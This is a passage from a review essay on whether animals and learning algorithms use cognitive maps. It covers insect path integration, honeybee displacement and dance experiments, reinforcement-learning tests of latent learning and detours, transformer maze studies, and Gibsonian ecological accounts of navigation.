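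But the stored vectors contain more information than the network uses. Because (30, 40) and (60, 0) start from the same origin, they fix the distance between A and B at 50 units. Ten such vectors would fix all 45 distances between ten sites. The vectors also stay the same wherever the insect goes. It is hard to deny that they form a small map centred on the nest in the loose sense of "cognitive map", though not in the strict sense, because the arrangement of the memories does not mirror the arrangement of the sites. The route landmarks have a much weaker claim to be a map, because each one only links a sight to a direction to walk.

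This disagreement is partly about whether "map" refers to what an animal stores or to what it can do with it. Biegler, in *Functional Considerations in Animal Navigation*, argues that the read-out, the process that turns stored information into a path, matters as much as the store. He thinks people overlook this because they read routes off a street map so easily that the routes seem to come from the map alone. In one of his examples, an animal has learned which way to go from each of many places. These associations form a map of sorts, but the animal only looks up the one for the place where it is. If each association also records where the response leads, the animal can follow a chain of them before it moves and find new routes through familiar places.

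The same distinction applies to Cruse and Wehner's network. Two ants could have identical stored vectors but differ in how they use them. The first can subtract only its current position from a stored vector, while the second can subtract any stored vector from any other. If both walk to A and find it empty, they take the same shortcut to B. They behave differently if someone carries them to A, or if they need to know before leaving the nest how far apart A and B are. The shortcut is therefore good evidence that an ant has stored B's position relative to the nest and tracks its own position in the same coordinates, but it is not evidence that the ant can work out how two remote places are related.

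Biegler therefore regards shortcuts as computationally simple. He also holds that a path integrator with several stored destinations easily provides the metric representation that people expect of a cognitive map, so he would say nearly the opposite of Cruse and Wehner, who describe a very similar system as working without a map. He finds other abilities more revealing, such as planning a route around a new obstacle or judging from a distance whether a neighbour has entered one's territory. *Navigating space and the developing mind* criticises the equation of shortcuts with cognitive maps. It quotes an older argument that wolves must have a map because, among other things, they can return from any direction to where they left their pups, but they could do that by path integration.

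### Honeybees in the wrong place

Researchers have applied Bennett's control for path integration to honeybees by moving them before they set off for a goal. Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, caught honeybees as they left the hive or a feeder, released them somewhere unexpected and recorded their complete flights by radar. Foragers first flew straight along the course they had been on when captured. They then flew slowly, often changing direction, and finally flew fast and straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then to the hive. These last flights began all around the hive, much too far away for the bees to see the surroundings of either goal. Menzel and colleagues concluded that bees have a map-like memory because they can set a course from any point in familiar territory and choose between at least two goals.

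Cruse and Wehner explain most of this with the existing parts of their model. Suppose the feeder is east of the hive and the experimenter moves a homing bee north from the feeder. The path integrator sends the bee west, and its sum reaches zero somewhere north of the hive. The bee searches until it finds a landmark that it associates with a homeward direction, and then flies home. In their simulation, seven such landmarks were enough. The real bees had spent three to six days getting to know the area around the hive, so they may well have learned such associations.

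The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner suggest that in these bees the inbound and outbound units were both active and alternated, with a landmark steering the bee home and the path integrator steering it towards food. But the path integrator is still off by the distance the experimenter moved the bee, so by itself it would lead the bee back to the release site. Only a mixture of the two directions could point anywhere near the feeder. Cruse and Wehner also don't know why the outbound unit would be active in these bees. A reviewer of their article suggested a simpler explanation, that the bees had met a landmark from the outward journey. Either explanation is possible, but both were proposed after the result, and neither predicts which bees will visit the feeder.

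### The clock-shift experiment

Landmark memories of this kind depend on a compass. Bees use the sun, correcting for its movement with their internal clock. Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) therefore disturbed the clock by keeping bees under general anaesthetic for six hours, in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. If a bee has learned to fly northeast from a landmark, a wrong clock should send it in the wrong direction and leave it even more lost, whereas a bee that steers by a map of the terrain should still get home.

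In Cheeseman and colleagues' first experiment, in an open field with an almost flat skyline, the treated bees set off in a direction about 62 degrees from that of the untreated bees. Yet 19 of the 24 treated bees got home, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated bees, and the researchers found no difference in how long the flights home took. These samples are small for showing that a treatment has no effect. When the researchers compared "no effect" with a wide range of effects, up to a devastating one, the data favoured "no effect" by about 3.5 to 1. When they considered only effects of up to 20%, the data favoured neither side. The wide range is the fairer comparison, since the landmark hypothesis predicts that many treated bees will get lost.

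Thirteen specialists in insect navigation disputed the conclusion in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014). They point out that an insect can steer without a compass by turning until what it sees best matches a remembered view. They reconstructed the skyline around the site at about the resolution of a bee's eye. At two of the release points, a bee that turned to best match the view from the feeder toward the hive would end up facing roughly toward the hive. They also suspect that the anaesthetic erased the path integrator's home vector instead of shifting the compass. The "shifted" direction happened to point at the feeder where the bees had trained, and at least eight of the 24 treated bees flew there first.

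Both release points in the reconstruction come from Cheeseman and colleagues' second experiment, in which a row of bushes gave the bees an obvious guide and the treated bees did not set off in the wrong direction. Cheeseman and colleagues report that the skyline in their first experiment varied by no more than two degrees, about the smallest difference a bee can see. Cheung and colleagues reply that a flying bee also sees the ground below, but they did not test whether the ground at this site gives enough guidance. So the experiment is a problem for landmark memories that depend on the sun, including those in Cruse and Wehner's network, provided that the anaesthetic did shift the compass. It does not rule out a network that matches views.

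### Food sites that bees know only from a dance

A honeybee that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive, which indicates the food's distance and its direction relative to the sun. Other bees can use the dance to fly to a place they have never visited. Menzel, Kirbach and colleagues (2011), in *A Common Frame of Reference for Learned and Communicated Vectors*, trained bees to fly to one feeder, emptied it, and then let them follow dances indicating another. Both feeders were 650 metres from the hive. When their directions from the hive differed by 30 degrees, five of 23 bees that reached one feeder flew on to the other before going home, but none did at 60 degrees.

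At 30 degrees the two feeders are about 340 metres apart, while at 60 degrees they are as far from each other as from the hive. The bees therefore seemed to take distance into account. With both feeders 300 metres from the hive, 7 of 16 bees flew from one feeder to the other at 30 degrees, and 3 of 15 did at 60 degrees. They had no beacon or useful skyline to guide them.

Menzel and colleagues accept that either a map or an extended form of vector integration could explain these flights. Cruse and Wehner's network could produce the crossing with its usual subtraction, provided that a dance can supply a reference vector. The network could not choose by distance, because the path integrator's output is scaled to a length of 1 before it reaches the rest of the network. But the distances are available before that scaling. The length of the current vector is the distance to the hive, and the length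 of the difference between the reference and current vectors is the distance to the other feeder. A bee could compare the two with a slightly better read-out and no additional memories.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, came close to carrying out the test that Cruse and Wehner had proposed for ants. They caught bees leaving the hive after following a dance and released them at one of five distant sites. At first the bees did roughly what the network predicts, flying in about the direction the dance had indicated, as if they were still starting from the hive. This took them towards a "virtual feeder" where there was no food. But in the search that followed, many moved towards the real feeder. Depending on the release site, 17% to 94% of the bees came closer to the real feeder than to the virtual one.

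These bees had never found food at the real feeder, so they should not have had landmark memories that pointed to it. However, the highest percentages came from release sites east of the feeder, and the hive was to the west, so a bee that drifted homeward while searching would also have come closer to the real feeder. But Wang and colleagues left the final flight home out of these figures, and some tracks contain separate runs at the real feeder, the virtual one and the release site, which are hard to explain by drift. Bees released in the east also cut their initial flights short, as if the ground below did not match what the dance had led them to expect. These findings are the most serious evidence that the 2011 network does not fully describe honeybees.

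A small addition to the model might account for it. Biegler describes how an animal can correct its path integrator by linking the view at a familiar place to the coordinates it usually has there, so that seeing the place again restores those coordinates. A displaced bee that could do this would recover its true position when it recognised a landmark, and could then subtract that position from the danced vector to get the direction of the real feeder. It would also pass Cruse and Wehner's test. But its landmarks would now have positions in the same coordinate system as its food sites, so it would be hard to maintain that no structure related these places to one another.

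Recent work has moved towards this middle ground. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators agree that a map requires at least several locations in one coordinate system and the ability to compute paths between arbitrary points. The paper also describes an intermediate case, a "vector map", which has several fixed points and vectors but no common frame for the whole space. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, now describes the bee's memory as a network of geographically defined places that develops from picture memories tied to compass directions. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can hold several path-integration vectors in long-term memory at once and recall them at a familiar place to get home. This is good evidence for a bank of vectors like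 the one in Cruse and Wehner's network, but Patel and colleagues present these abilities as requirements for a "vector-based mental map".

*Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025) reports an experiment in which bees had to leave the hive through tunnels that turned them up to 45 degrees to either side. When they flew out, they still headed towards the food. A path integrator that includes the tunnel in its running sum would produce this by the same subtraction as before, without relating the food site to any place but the hive.

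## Which learning algorithms pass latent-learning and detour tests

Cruse and Wehner switched their network's memories on and off by hand, so their model does not explain how an agent acquires such memories or what happens when they go out of date. Reinforcement learning algorithms specify both with explicit update rules. Because a programmer writes these rules, we know what the agent stores, and we can run it through Tolman's tests to see which kinds of storage are enough to pass.

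The theory treats a maze as a set of states (here, places), and the agent chooses an action in each. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by two steps is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Two routes, S–A1–A2–X and S–B1–B2–Y, leave a starting place S. An agent explores both many times without finding a reward. The experimenter then places it at X, where there is now a reward of 1, and returns it to S. If the agent learned the layout while exploring, it should head for A1. This test is stricter than Tolman and Honzik's experiment, in which the rats ran to the food themselves, because the agent makes no rewarded journey before the test. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used the same design to simulate Tolman's latent-learning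 and detour tasks on a grid in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*.

### Learning where the reward is

Q-learning, the standard model-free method, stores one number for each action in each place. After every move it adjusts the number for that move. In the notation of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of these algorithms, the rule is:

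Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent took action a in place s and arrived at s′, where it found the reward R(s′). The maximum is the value of the best action available from s′, γ is the discount, and the learning rate η is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time.

During the unrewarded exploration, every move's value stays at 0. Placing the agent at X changes none of these values because it made no move to get there, so back at S it still does not prefer A1. It has to reach X by chance. Even with a learning rate of 1, the first run to X raises only the value of the move from A2 to X, which becomes 1. The second run raises the move from A1 to A2 to 0.9, and the third raises the move from S to A1 to 0.81. With a learning rate of 0.5, that last value is only about 0.10 after three runs. In Tolman and Honzik's maze of fourteen units, the agent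 would need at least fourteen runs before the reward affected its first choice, while their rats needed one.

An eligibility trace, a fading record of recent choices, speeds this up by letting a single reward credit the whole run. It doesn't help here, because the agent placed at X has made no run for the reward to credit. Russek and colleagues' model-free agent failed even though it could look one step ahead before choosing.

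The successor representation passes. The entry M(s, j) in its table is the discounted number of visits to place j that the agent can expect after being in s. The rule has the same form as Q-learning, with a visit in place of the reward:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [1(s = j) + γ M(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same place and 0 otherwise. After enough exploration, the rows that matter are these:

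| From | A1 | A2 | X | B1 | B2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent keeps a separate list of the reward at each place. To value a place, it multiplies each entry in that place's row by the reward at the corresponding place and adds the results. Once the list has a 1 at X, the value of A1 is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 and the value of B1 is 0, so the agent goes to A1 on the first trial. (Carvalho and colleagues leave the current place out of the count, which would raise 0.81 to 0.9 but would not change the choice.) Here too, information about X had to travel back along the route, but it did so during exploration, before there was any reward.

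A rat using the same table would also pass Spence and Lippitt's test. When hungry, it would put the 1 at the food, and when thirsty, at the water, without needing to learn anything more about the maze.

A model-based planner stores the individual steps. Its transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in place s leads to s′, and it works out values from this model without moving. Value iteration, in the form that matches Q-learning, repeats the following for every place and action until the numbers settle:

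Q(s, a) ← Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the places s′ that the action might lead to. In the example, the resulting values are 1 for the move from A2 to X, 0.9 for the move from A1 to A2, and 0.81 for the move from S to A1. Q-learning reached the same values by actually making the moves.

Replay comes between the two. The agent keeps a record of its past moves and, while resting, applies the Q-learning rule to some of them again, using what it now knows about rewards. With a learning rate of 1, three remembered moves are enough if it replays them backwards from X, but it usually needs more if it replays them in random order. Richard Sutton's Dyna is the classic algorithm of this type. Something similar happens in rats, whose place cells fire in rapid sequences during rest. Carvalho and colleagues report that sequences running backwards along the route are associated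 with reaching a reward, while forward ones are more common before the animal sets off. A model by Mattar and Daw produces both patterns by replaying whichever memories would most improve the animal's upcoming choices.

### Learning that a route has changed

Now suppose the experimenter swaps the ends of the two routes, so that A2 leads to Y and B2 leads to X. The agent discovers this by being placed only at A2 and B2. The best first move from S is now to B1.

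The agent with the successor table goes to A1. Its experience at A2 and B2 corrected the rows for those places, but the rule updates the row for A1 only when the agent leaves A1. That row still has 0.81 under X, and the row for B1 still has 0. The planner goes to B1 because it has corrected two facts in its transition model, and every value it computes from the model is now right. An agent with replay also goes to B1 if it rests long enough and favours recent memories. It must favour recent ones because its old memory of stepping from A2 to X is now false.

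Russek and colleagues found the same pattern with a blocked corridor. After the agent had learned the shortest path to a reward, they put a barrier on the path and placed the agent beside it several times so that it could learn that the path was blocked. The successor agent updated its predictions for the place beside the barrier but not for the places leading up to it, and on its next trip it walked toward the barrier.

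They also built two hybrids. One stores single steps and computes a fresh successor table from them before each decision, and the other revises its table by replay. They devised a third test, which they call policy revaluation, to tell the first hybrid from a full planner. An agent learns to reach a reward from two starting points and then finds a larger reward elsewhere. The first hybrid keeps heading for the smaller reward because it predicts where it will go by assuming that it will behave as it did before.

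| Algorithm | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | fails | fails | fails |
| Successor table | passes | fails | fails |
| Successor table recomputed from single steps | passes | passes | fails |
| Q-learning with ample replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Successor table with ample replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Value iteration | passes | passes | passes |

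With too little replay, the Q-learner fails all three tests and the successor agent passes only the first. Bad settings can also make any of the successful algorithms fail. But Russek and colleagues found no settings that let a failing algorithm pass, because those algorithms lack the right information rather than enough practice.

Latent learning is weak evidence for a planner, since a table of long-run predictions also produces it. The detour test is harder. To pass it immediately, an agent must have stored facts about individual steps, so that it can correct one without changing the rest, and it needs a way to apply that correction to its choice at the start. A planner does this when it has to choose and an agent with replay does it beforehand, so the choice alone doesn't show which method the agent used. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the animal's rest or distracting it, which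 should hurt replay but not planning. The replay agent's record of steps also contains much the same facts as the planner's model, so it is unclear whether the replay agent lacks a map.

### Whether the successor table is a map

The literature is divided on whether the successor representation, which stores expected future visits, counts as a cognitive map. *Spatial Representations in the Human Brain* contrasts it with storing a complete map, which is more demanding. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* treats it as a type of cognitive map that the hippocampus may learn. Russek and colleagues call it "a sort of long-run transition model".

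The table meets the definition of a cognitive map used here. It has a row for every place, wherever the agent happens to be, and the entries relate places to one another. It even contains the single steps. If one takes the row for A1 in the original table and subtracts 0.9 times the row for A2, all that remains is a 1 under A1, which means that A2 always follows A1. In general, when the table is accurate, M = (I − γT)⁻¹, where T is the table of single steps averaged over the agent's habits and I is the identity matrix. Rearranging gives:

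T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

Carvalho and colleagues say that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions. They are right in that the agent can't use this information, because the algorithm has no step for recovering it from the representation. The ant's stored vectors likewise contain more information than the ant can use.

It is an odd map, though, because it mixes the layout of the maze with the agent's habits. Suppose the agent turns towards A1 nine times out of ten. The entry for X in the row for S is then 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.66, and the entry for Y is 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.07, although the two places are equally far from S. The table can also be inconsistent. After the swap, the row for A1 predicts a visit to X by way of A2, but the row for A2 predicts no visit to X.

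Random exploration removes most of the bias from habit. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of observations from random walks through simulated mazes. For any two places x and y, the network estimates how much more likely a walk is to be at y a given number of steps after being at x than at a random time. They prove that in an idealised random walk, over very short times, these probabilities determine the length of the shortest path from x to y around any walls. Over longer times, the probabilities show which regions are connected. If two rooms are joined by a narrow doorway, a walker's position soon stops depending on which corner it started in, but depends on which room it started in for much longer.

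To reach a goal, their agent uses a second network to predict where each possible move would take it, then picks the move that most improves its chances of arriving. It simulates only one step ahead. Kong and colleagues report that it can plan long routes through mazes and that its internal representations have properties of a "multiscale cognitive map". That description is fair for relations between places, but both networks stay fixed while the agent travels, so a wall added after training should cause errors much like those the swap causes with the successor table. Their main tests set new goals in an unchanged maze, so they test latent learning rather than detours.

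### People and rats compared with the algorithms

Momennejad and colleagues gave people a task with the same structure as the worked example, which Carvalho and colleagues describe. One sequence of pictures ended in $10 and another in $1. The participants then saw only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final steps swapped. Q-learning should fail in both cases, a planner should succeed in both, and a successor table should succeed only when the rewards were swapped. The participants adjusted to both changes, but significantly better to the change in rewards. They also did worse on a version of policy revaluation than on the change in rewards.

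Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor table with a model. Carvalho and colleagues describe a simpler possibility, based on a model by Geerts and colleagues, in which the learner also tracks how its predictions vary together. Because the predictions for A1 and A2 rose together during training, evidence against the prediction for A2 also lowers the prediction for A1. Such a learner can partly adapt to a changed route without simulating any journey, so partial success on a detour test can be explained without planning.

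The closest comparison for navigation itself is *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022), which used an open maze of 10 by 10 squares with a hidden goal that never moved. Nine rats ran the maze in a real room, and 18 people ran it in virtual reality. After training both groups with every square in place, the experimenters removed squares to make 25 successive layouts. Each layout had ten trials of up to 45 seconds, from different starting points. On many layouts, both species reached the goal on the first trial.

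The researchers compared each individual with three algorithms: a Q-learner with eligibility traces, a successor agent, and a planner that searched its learned model for the shortest route. They first fed each algorithm the individual's own moves and calculated the probability it gave to each next move. The successor agent best predicted the moves in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. They then let each algorithm run the mazes itself, with settings fitted to each individual. The planner reached the goal more often than the other two algorithms, and more often than both people and rats on the first five trials of a layout. The Q-learner did worst, and its performance declined as the starting points became harder. The routes of both species were most similar in overall shape to those of the successor agent.

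Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the successor agent best explains both species in all of these analyses. (De Cothi and one of his co-authors on the maze study also co-wrote the review.) The maze study's own results are somewhat more mixed. In the first five trials on a new layout, which matter most for detours, people's paths were closer to the planner's than to the successor agent's. The successor agent's difficulty with each layout matched the rats' no better than the planner's did.

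The successor agent can do well here despite failing the strict detour test because it corrects its table over the ten trials it gets on each layout. The study is good evidence against a pure Q-learner in both species. It is weaker evidence against planning, because the only planner in the comparison searched perfectly. The comparison did not include a planner that looks just a few steps ahead or a successor agent that replays its memories. If the successor table counts as a map in the loose sense, the study also does not compare an agent that has a map with one that doesn't.

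### Networks that work from stored episodes

The agents so far have a table with a labelled entry for each place. Training a neural network adjusts many connection weights at once, and it is less obvious what the network learns besides its task. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that such networks mostly fail to learn what they have no present use for. In their best-known example, a language model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer whom Plato taught but often cannot answer who taught Aristotle, even though it can easily do so when the sentence is in its prompt.

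Lampinen and colleagues also define the failure for mazes. The network receives the name of a maze, the agent's observations and actions so far, and a target object, and learns to output the best next move. Suppose it has only had to find one object in a maze, but passed a second on the way, and has learned to find objects of the second kind in other mazes. A rat in that position would know where to find the second object. They claim that the network generally won't, because training on the route to one object does not store the route to the other in its weights.

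Lampinen and colleagues propose episodic memory, a store of particular past experiences, as a remedy. The network retrieves the record of an earlier trip and uses it as input when choosing. They tested what they call oracle retrieval, which supplies relevant episodes so the network doesn't have to find them, and report that it improved performance on many of their latent-learning tasks. The network also needed training examples in which the answer depended on information earlier in the same example. The results show what a good memory could do, but not how a network would search it.

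An agent that records its trips and consults the record when it gets hungry would pass a latent-learning test without having worked out any layout while exploring. If it builds a map, it may do so only when it consults the record. This complicates Tolman's inference, because passing the test shows only that the agent kept some usable information from exploring, which could be a raw record.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied a network that works this way. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on many mazes. In each maze, the network received the agent's present location and a record of someone else's exploration, including any rewards, and learned to output the best move. They then froze its weights and tested it in mazes where every place looked different from anything in training, so whatever it learned about a new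 maze had to come from the record.

In open 5-by-5 grids, with starting points at least six steps from the goal, the transformer performed almost optimally once the record contained a single reward. Two Q-learning agents, one with a table and one with a neural network, did much worse. When the record showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices, and often went through squares missing from the record. The Q-learners had gone over the same record until their values settled, so they had the full benefit of replay, but they had no knowledge of moves missing from the record.

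The transformer's shortcuts were new to each maze, but it had learned in training how the squares fit together because the grid was always the same. Only the appearance of the squares and the place of the reward changed. On an open grid, the transformer could also have found shortcuts by adding up the recorded moves and taking the difference between two positions, as the ant does. The test therefore rules out a memorised route but does not distinguish a map from path integration.

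Fang and Rajan also used branching mazes shaped like a family tree, where adding up moves doesn't help. The transformer again learned from fewer rewards than the Q-learners. Its advantage was clear at starting points that appeared in the record only after the last reward. A Q-learner can't learn a route from these points because the recorded moves lead away from the goal. The transformer had apparently learned that a step from one place to another can usually be reversed. Language models fail to make this kind of inference about facts, such as one relating Plato and Aristotle, unless the sentence stating the fact is in the prompt.

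Fang and Rajan examined the network's internal workings and found that it computes intermediate results while reading the record, stores them alongside the memories and looks them up when it has to choose. They concluded that this is neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. As with the successor table, much of the computation is done before the choice. They could not have identified this method from the network's behaviour in the mazes, because a planner with the same knowledge of grids could have made the same choices.

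Replay also explains the results in *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026), which studies a network of oscillators. Each oscillator produces a steady rhythm, and the network stores information in their relative timing. The network marks connections for change while it acts, then changes them in a phase modelled on deep sleep. In a phase modelled on dreaming, it replays altered versions of recent experience. Replay raised its success rate in mazes by 45.5 percentage points. Trappe reports that replay after unrewarded exploration produces both latent learning, tested by whether the agent succeeds as soon as a reward appears, and detour ability, tested by whether it finds new paths.

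This pattern is consistent with an internal model, as Trappe says, but Q-learning with enough replay also passes both tests, and it stores only action values and a record of past moves. Trappe describes the experiments as small-scale and intended to make the claims testable. Testing whether the timing of the oscillators encodes the layout would require changing that timing and seeing whether the agent's route changes accordingly.

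### Language models

In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues published CogEval, an early attempt to test language models for cognitive maps. They described mazes and similar networks of connected places in words and asked eight models to find routes. The models solved some of the simpler problems but invented connections between places and got caught in loops. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is of historical interest. The design had merit because an invented connection is direct evidence that a model's answer does not come from an accurate record of the maze.

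In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim to provide the first explicit evidence of latent learning in large language models. They trained six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, first without rewards and then in the ordinary way, with rewards for correct answers. They tested the models on mathematics problems, and in other experiments had models operate computer and phone screens.

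The unrewarded phase raised every model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems, by between 2.4 and 12.9 points. The largest gain was from 9.4% to 22.3%. After the rewarded phase, the models also scored slightly higher than copies that had received rewards throughout, by between 0.4 and 3.1 points. Two of the six sets have only 30 and 40 problems, and five additional correct answers on them account for 2.5 points of the 3.1-point advantage.

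The bigger problem is that the unrewarded phase reinforces whatever the model already does. The model answers each question several times, and training then makes all of those answers more likely, right or wrong, within limits on how far the model may change. Xiong and colleagues prove that this can only help, provided that the model already tends to produce the more useful words. On that assumption, training strengthens an existing tendency, and the model doesn't need to learn anything about an environment. The procedure comes close to implementing the version of habit theory that did without reward.

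Performance did improve after unrewarded practice, but not in the way that habit theory had trouble explaining. A set of mathematics problems contains no places or routes, so the experiment can't distinguish a map from a substitute for one. A closer equivalent of Tolman's tests would let a language model explore an unfamiliar maze or computer program without a task, give it a goal there for the first time, and then change a single connection some distance from the start.

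## Navigation guided by what the traveller sees

Programmers usually give a maze-learning algorithm a label for each place, so it never has to work out where it is, whereas animals have to go by what they perceive. The American psychologist James J. Gibson thought that a moving animal's surroundings contain enough information about the way to go that it needs neither a chain of trained turns nor a map in its head. Ecological psychology, the school that grew out of his work, studies this information and how animals learn to pick it up. The philosopher van Woerkum (2023) defends Gibson's account in *Animal navigation without mental representation* and extends it to animals that navigate by smell.

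### Vistas and transitions

Gibson divided the environment into vistas. A vista is what an animal can see from an extended region, such as a room or a clearing, rather than a single point. Hills, buildings and dense trees hide other vistas. Gibson called the visible boundary between such an obstacle and the area it hides an occluding edge. When someone walks round the corner of a building, the next street gradually comes into view at such an edge, while the street behind them disappears. Gibson called this change a transition.

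Transitions are reversible. A walker who steps back brings the first street into view again, and can learn in this way how places out of sight connect to the place in view. No two vistas in a natural habitat look the same, so a sequence of vistas and transitions specifies one route. A walker who follows the vistas in order can reach a distant place without knowing its distance or direction.

Gibson wrote in 1979 that neither habits nor maps could explain how travellers find their way. He objected to maps by asking, "who is the internal perceiver to look at the map?" If using a map requires someone who can already see and find their way, then putting one in the head explains nothing. This objection is fair against the idea of a picture in the brain, but weaker where a designer has specified how the stored information is used. Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant subtracts one vector from another,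 and a model-based planner applies a formula to its table of steps, so neither requires an internal perceiver.

In 1983, the psychologist Harry Heft tested the importance of transitions by showing people films of a route. Some saw only the transitions, some only the vistas, and some both. Van Woerkum reports that those who watched the transitions then found their way along the real route better and more confidently than those who watched the vistas. They did only slightly worse than those who saw both. Heft's viewers also became sensitive to the order of the transitions.

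The experiments are good evidence that people learn a route largely from the places where new views open up. The viewers still stored something, since they had to remember the film when they reached the real route. Their memory could be what Tolman called a strip map, a record of one path to a goal. The experiments tested only the route in the film, so they don't show how people find detours or shortcuts.

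The ecological account predicts that animals will normally keep to routes that take them past food and other useful things, even when a shorter way exists. In repetitions of the Sunburst experiment, many rats ignored the shortcut, which fits this prediction but fits habit theory equally well.

### Van Woerkum's objections to maps

Van Woerkum's opponents believe that the senses deliver too little information for complex navigation, so the brain has to enrich it with memories, expectations and maps. He calls them "enrichment" thinkers, a term from the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson, and has three objections to their view.

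Heft suspects that crediting animals with maps is anthropomorphic. He has argued that people can picture a landscape from above because earlier generations invented maps, compass directions and the idea of abstract space, and because children grow up using these inventions. If so, a researcher who credits a bat with a view from above is assuming it has an ability that depends on human inventions. This might explain why psychologists so readily think of the map hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. The objection also applies mainly to the strict sense of "cognitive map". An ant that stores the distance and direction of two food sites from its nest has related places to one another without picturing anything from above.

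Van Woerkum also objects that map theories neglect the animal's body and habitat. Wiener and colleagues (2011) arranged navigational abilities in a "toolkit" of four levels. The lowest level holds basic skills of sensing and moving, and the second holds tools such as landmarks and compass headings. The third holds cognitive maps, which Wiener and colleagues describe as independent of any particular sense. The top level holds signs, language and printed maps, which only humans have. Van Woerkum finds it unlikely that evolution tied an animal's simple skills to its body and habitat but not its complex ones. Yet an ant that counts its steps and an insect that judges distance by watching the ground move past beneath it may both store a distance and a direction. The stored information then has the same form, although the senses differ. The objection is more useful as advice to experimenters, who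 should find out what an animal can smell, feel and hear before they conclude that it had no cues to guide it.

Both complaints depend on a third, that the information reaching the senses isn't poor. Van Woerkum's main example is the albatross, which travels hundreds of kilometres over an ocean that looks featureless to us. Albatrosses can smell dimethyl sulphide, a gas that forms when plankton such as krill graze on microscopic algae. The algae grow best where underwater mountains push nutrients up to the surface, so over thousands of square kilometres the smell reflects the shape of the seabed. Although the ocean has no occluding edges, it has stretches where the smell rises, falls or stays constant, which van Woerkum calls segments, and marked changes between them, which he calls shifts. A route to food might consist of a slight rise, a steeper rise, a constant strong smell, a slight fall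 and a constant weak smell.

The chemistry gives the bird something to navigate by, and van Woerkum proposes that it follows such sequences. Gabrielle Nevitt, whose research on the gas underlies his proposal, has suggested that albatrosses build up a map of these features over time. A bird within a strong-smelling stretch also can't tell from the smell alone which part of its journey it has reached. It has to keep some trace of the earlier stretches and know which one should come next. That knowledge is close to the record of connections that the detour test requires.

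Van Woerkum's other example has the same difficulty. Navigators in Micronesia divide a voyage into stages using a reference island, or etak, which appears to move backwards beneath one star after another as the canoe advances. The island is normally below the horizon and may not exist. Van Woerkum follows the anthropologist Tim Ingold in treating it as a way to say how far the voyage has progressed, not to fix the canoe's position. Even so, the sailor keeps track of something he can't perceive, so this is an odd example for a theory without inner representations.

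### Heading for a place that is out of sight

An animal that sets off towards food it can't yet perceive seems to need some representation of where it is going. Van Woerkum replies that it can learn its destination piece by piece, first finding a nearby food source and later venturing beyond it, until the short trip has become part of a longer one. Similarly, someone standing in front of an apple tree can see that there are apples to gather, even if the leaves hide them, because walking up, climbing and picking have become parts of one activity. On this account, the animal responds to each opportunity as it comes, having learned from experience where each one leads, and never calculates the distance and direction of its goal.

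Spence and Lippitt's Y-maze is a hard case for this reply. The hungry and the thirsty rats had the same training and the same view at the fork, yet they tended to choose different sides. An ecological psychologist can say that hunger changes what the left arm offers, but the arm offers food only to a rat that has learned what is at the end of it. Training must therefore have made a lasting change in the rat, one that would have misled it if the experimenter had moved the food. That change comes close to an internal representation as defined earlier, even if all it contains is "food on the left". The ecological account can therefore do without maps more easily than it can do without representations altogether, which is the aim stated in van Woerkum's title.

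### Fruit bats released beyond their range

Rescorla, who distinguished the loose and strict senses of "cognitive map", thinks that many feats of navigation are difficult or impossible to explain without a map in the loose sense. In one of his examples, a 2011 experiment, Tsoar and colleagues carried Egyptian fruit bats in a cloth bag to a large crater 44 kilometres outside the bats' normal range and released them. The bats were disoriented at first but then flew back, either to their home cave or to a familiar feeding site, depending on whether they were hungry.

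According to van Woerkum, the procedure prevented the bats from using path integration, following a known route or flying towards a familiar object in view. Rescorla concludes that the bats worked out where they were from what they could perceive and then computed a route, which requires a large-scale representation of where landmarks are.

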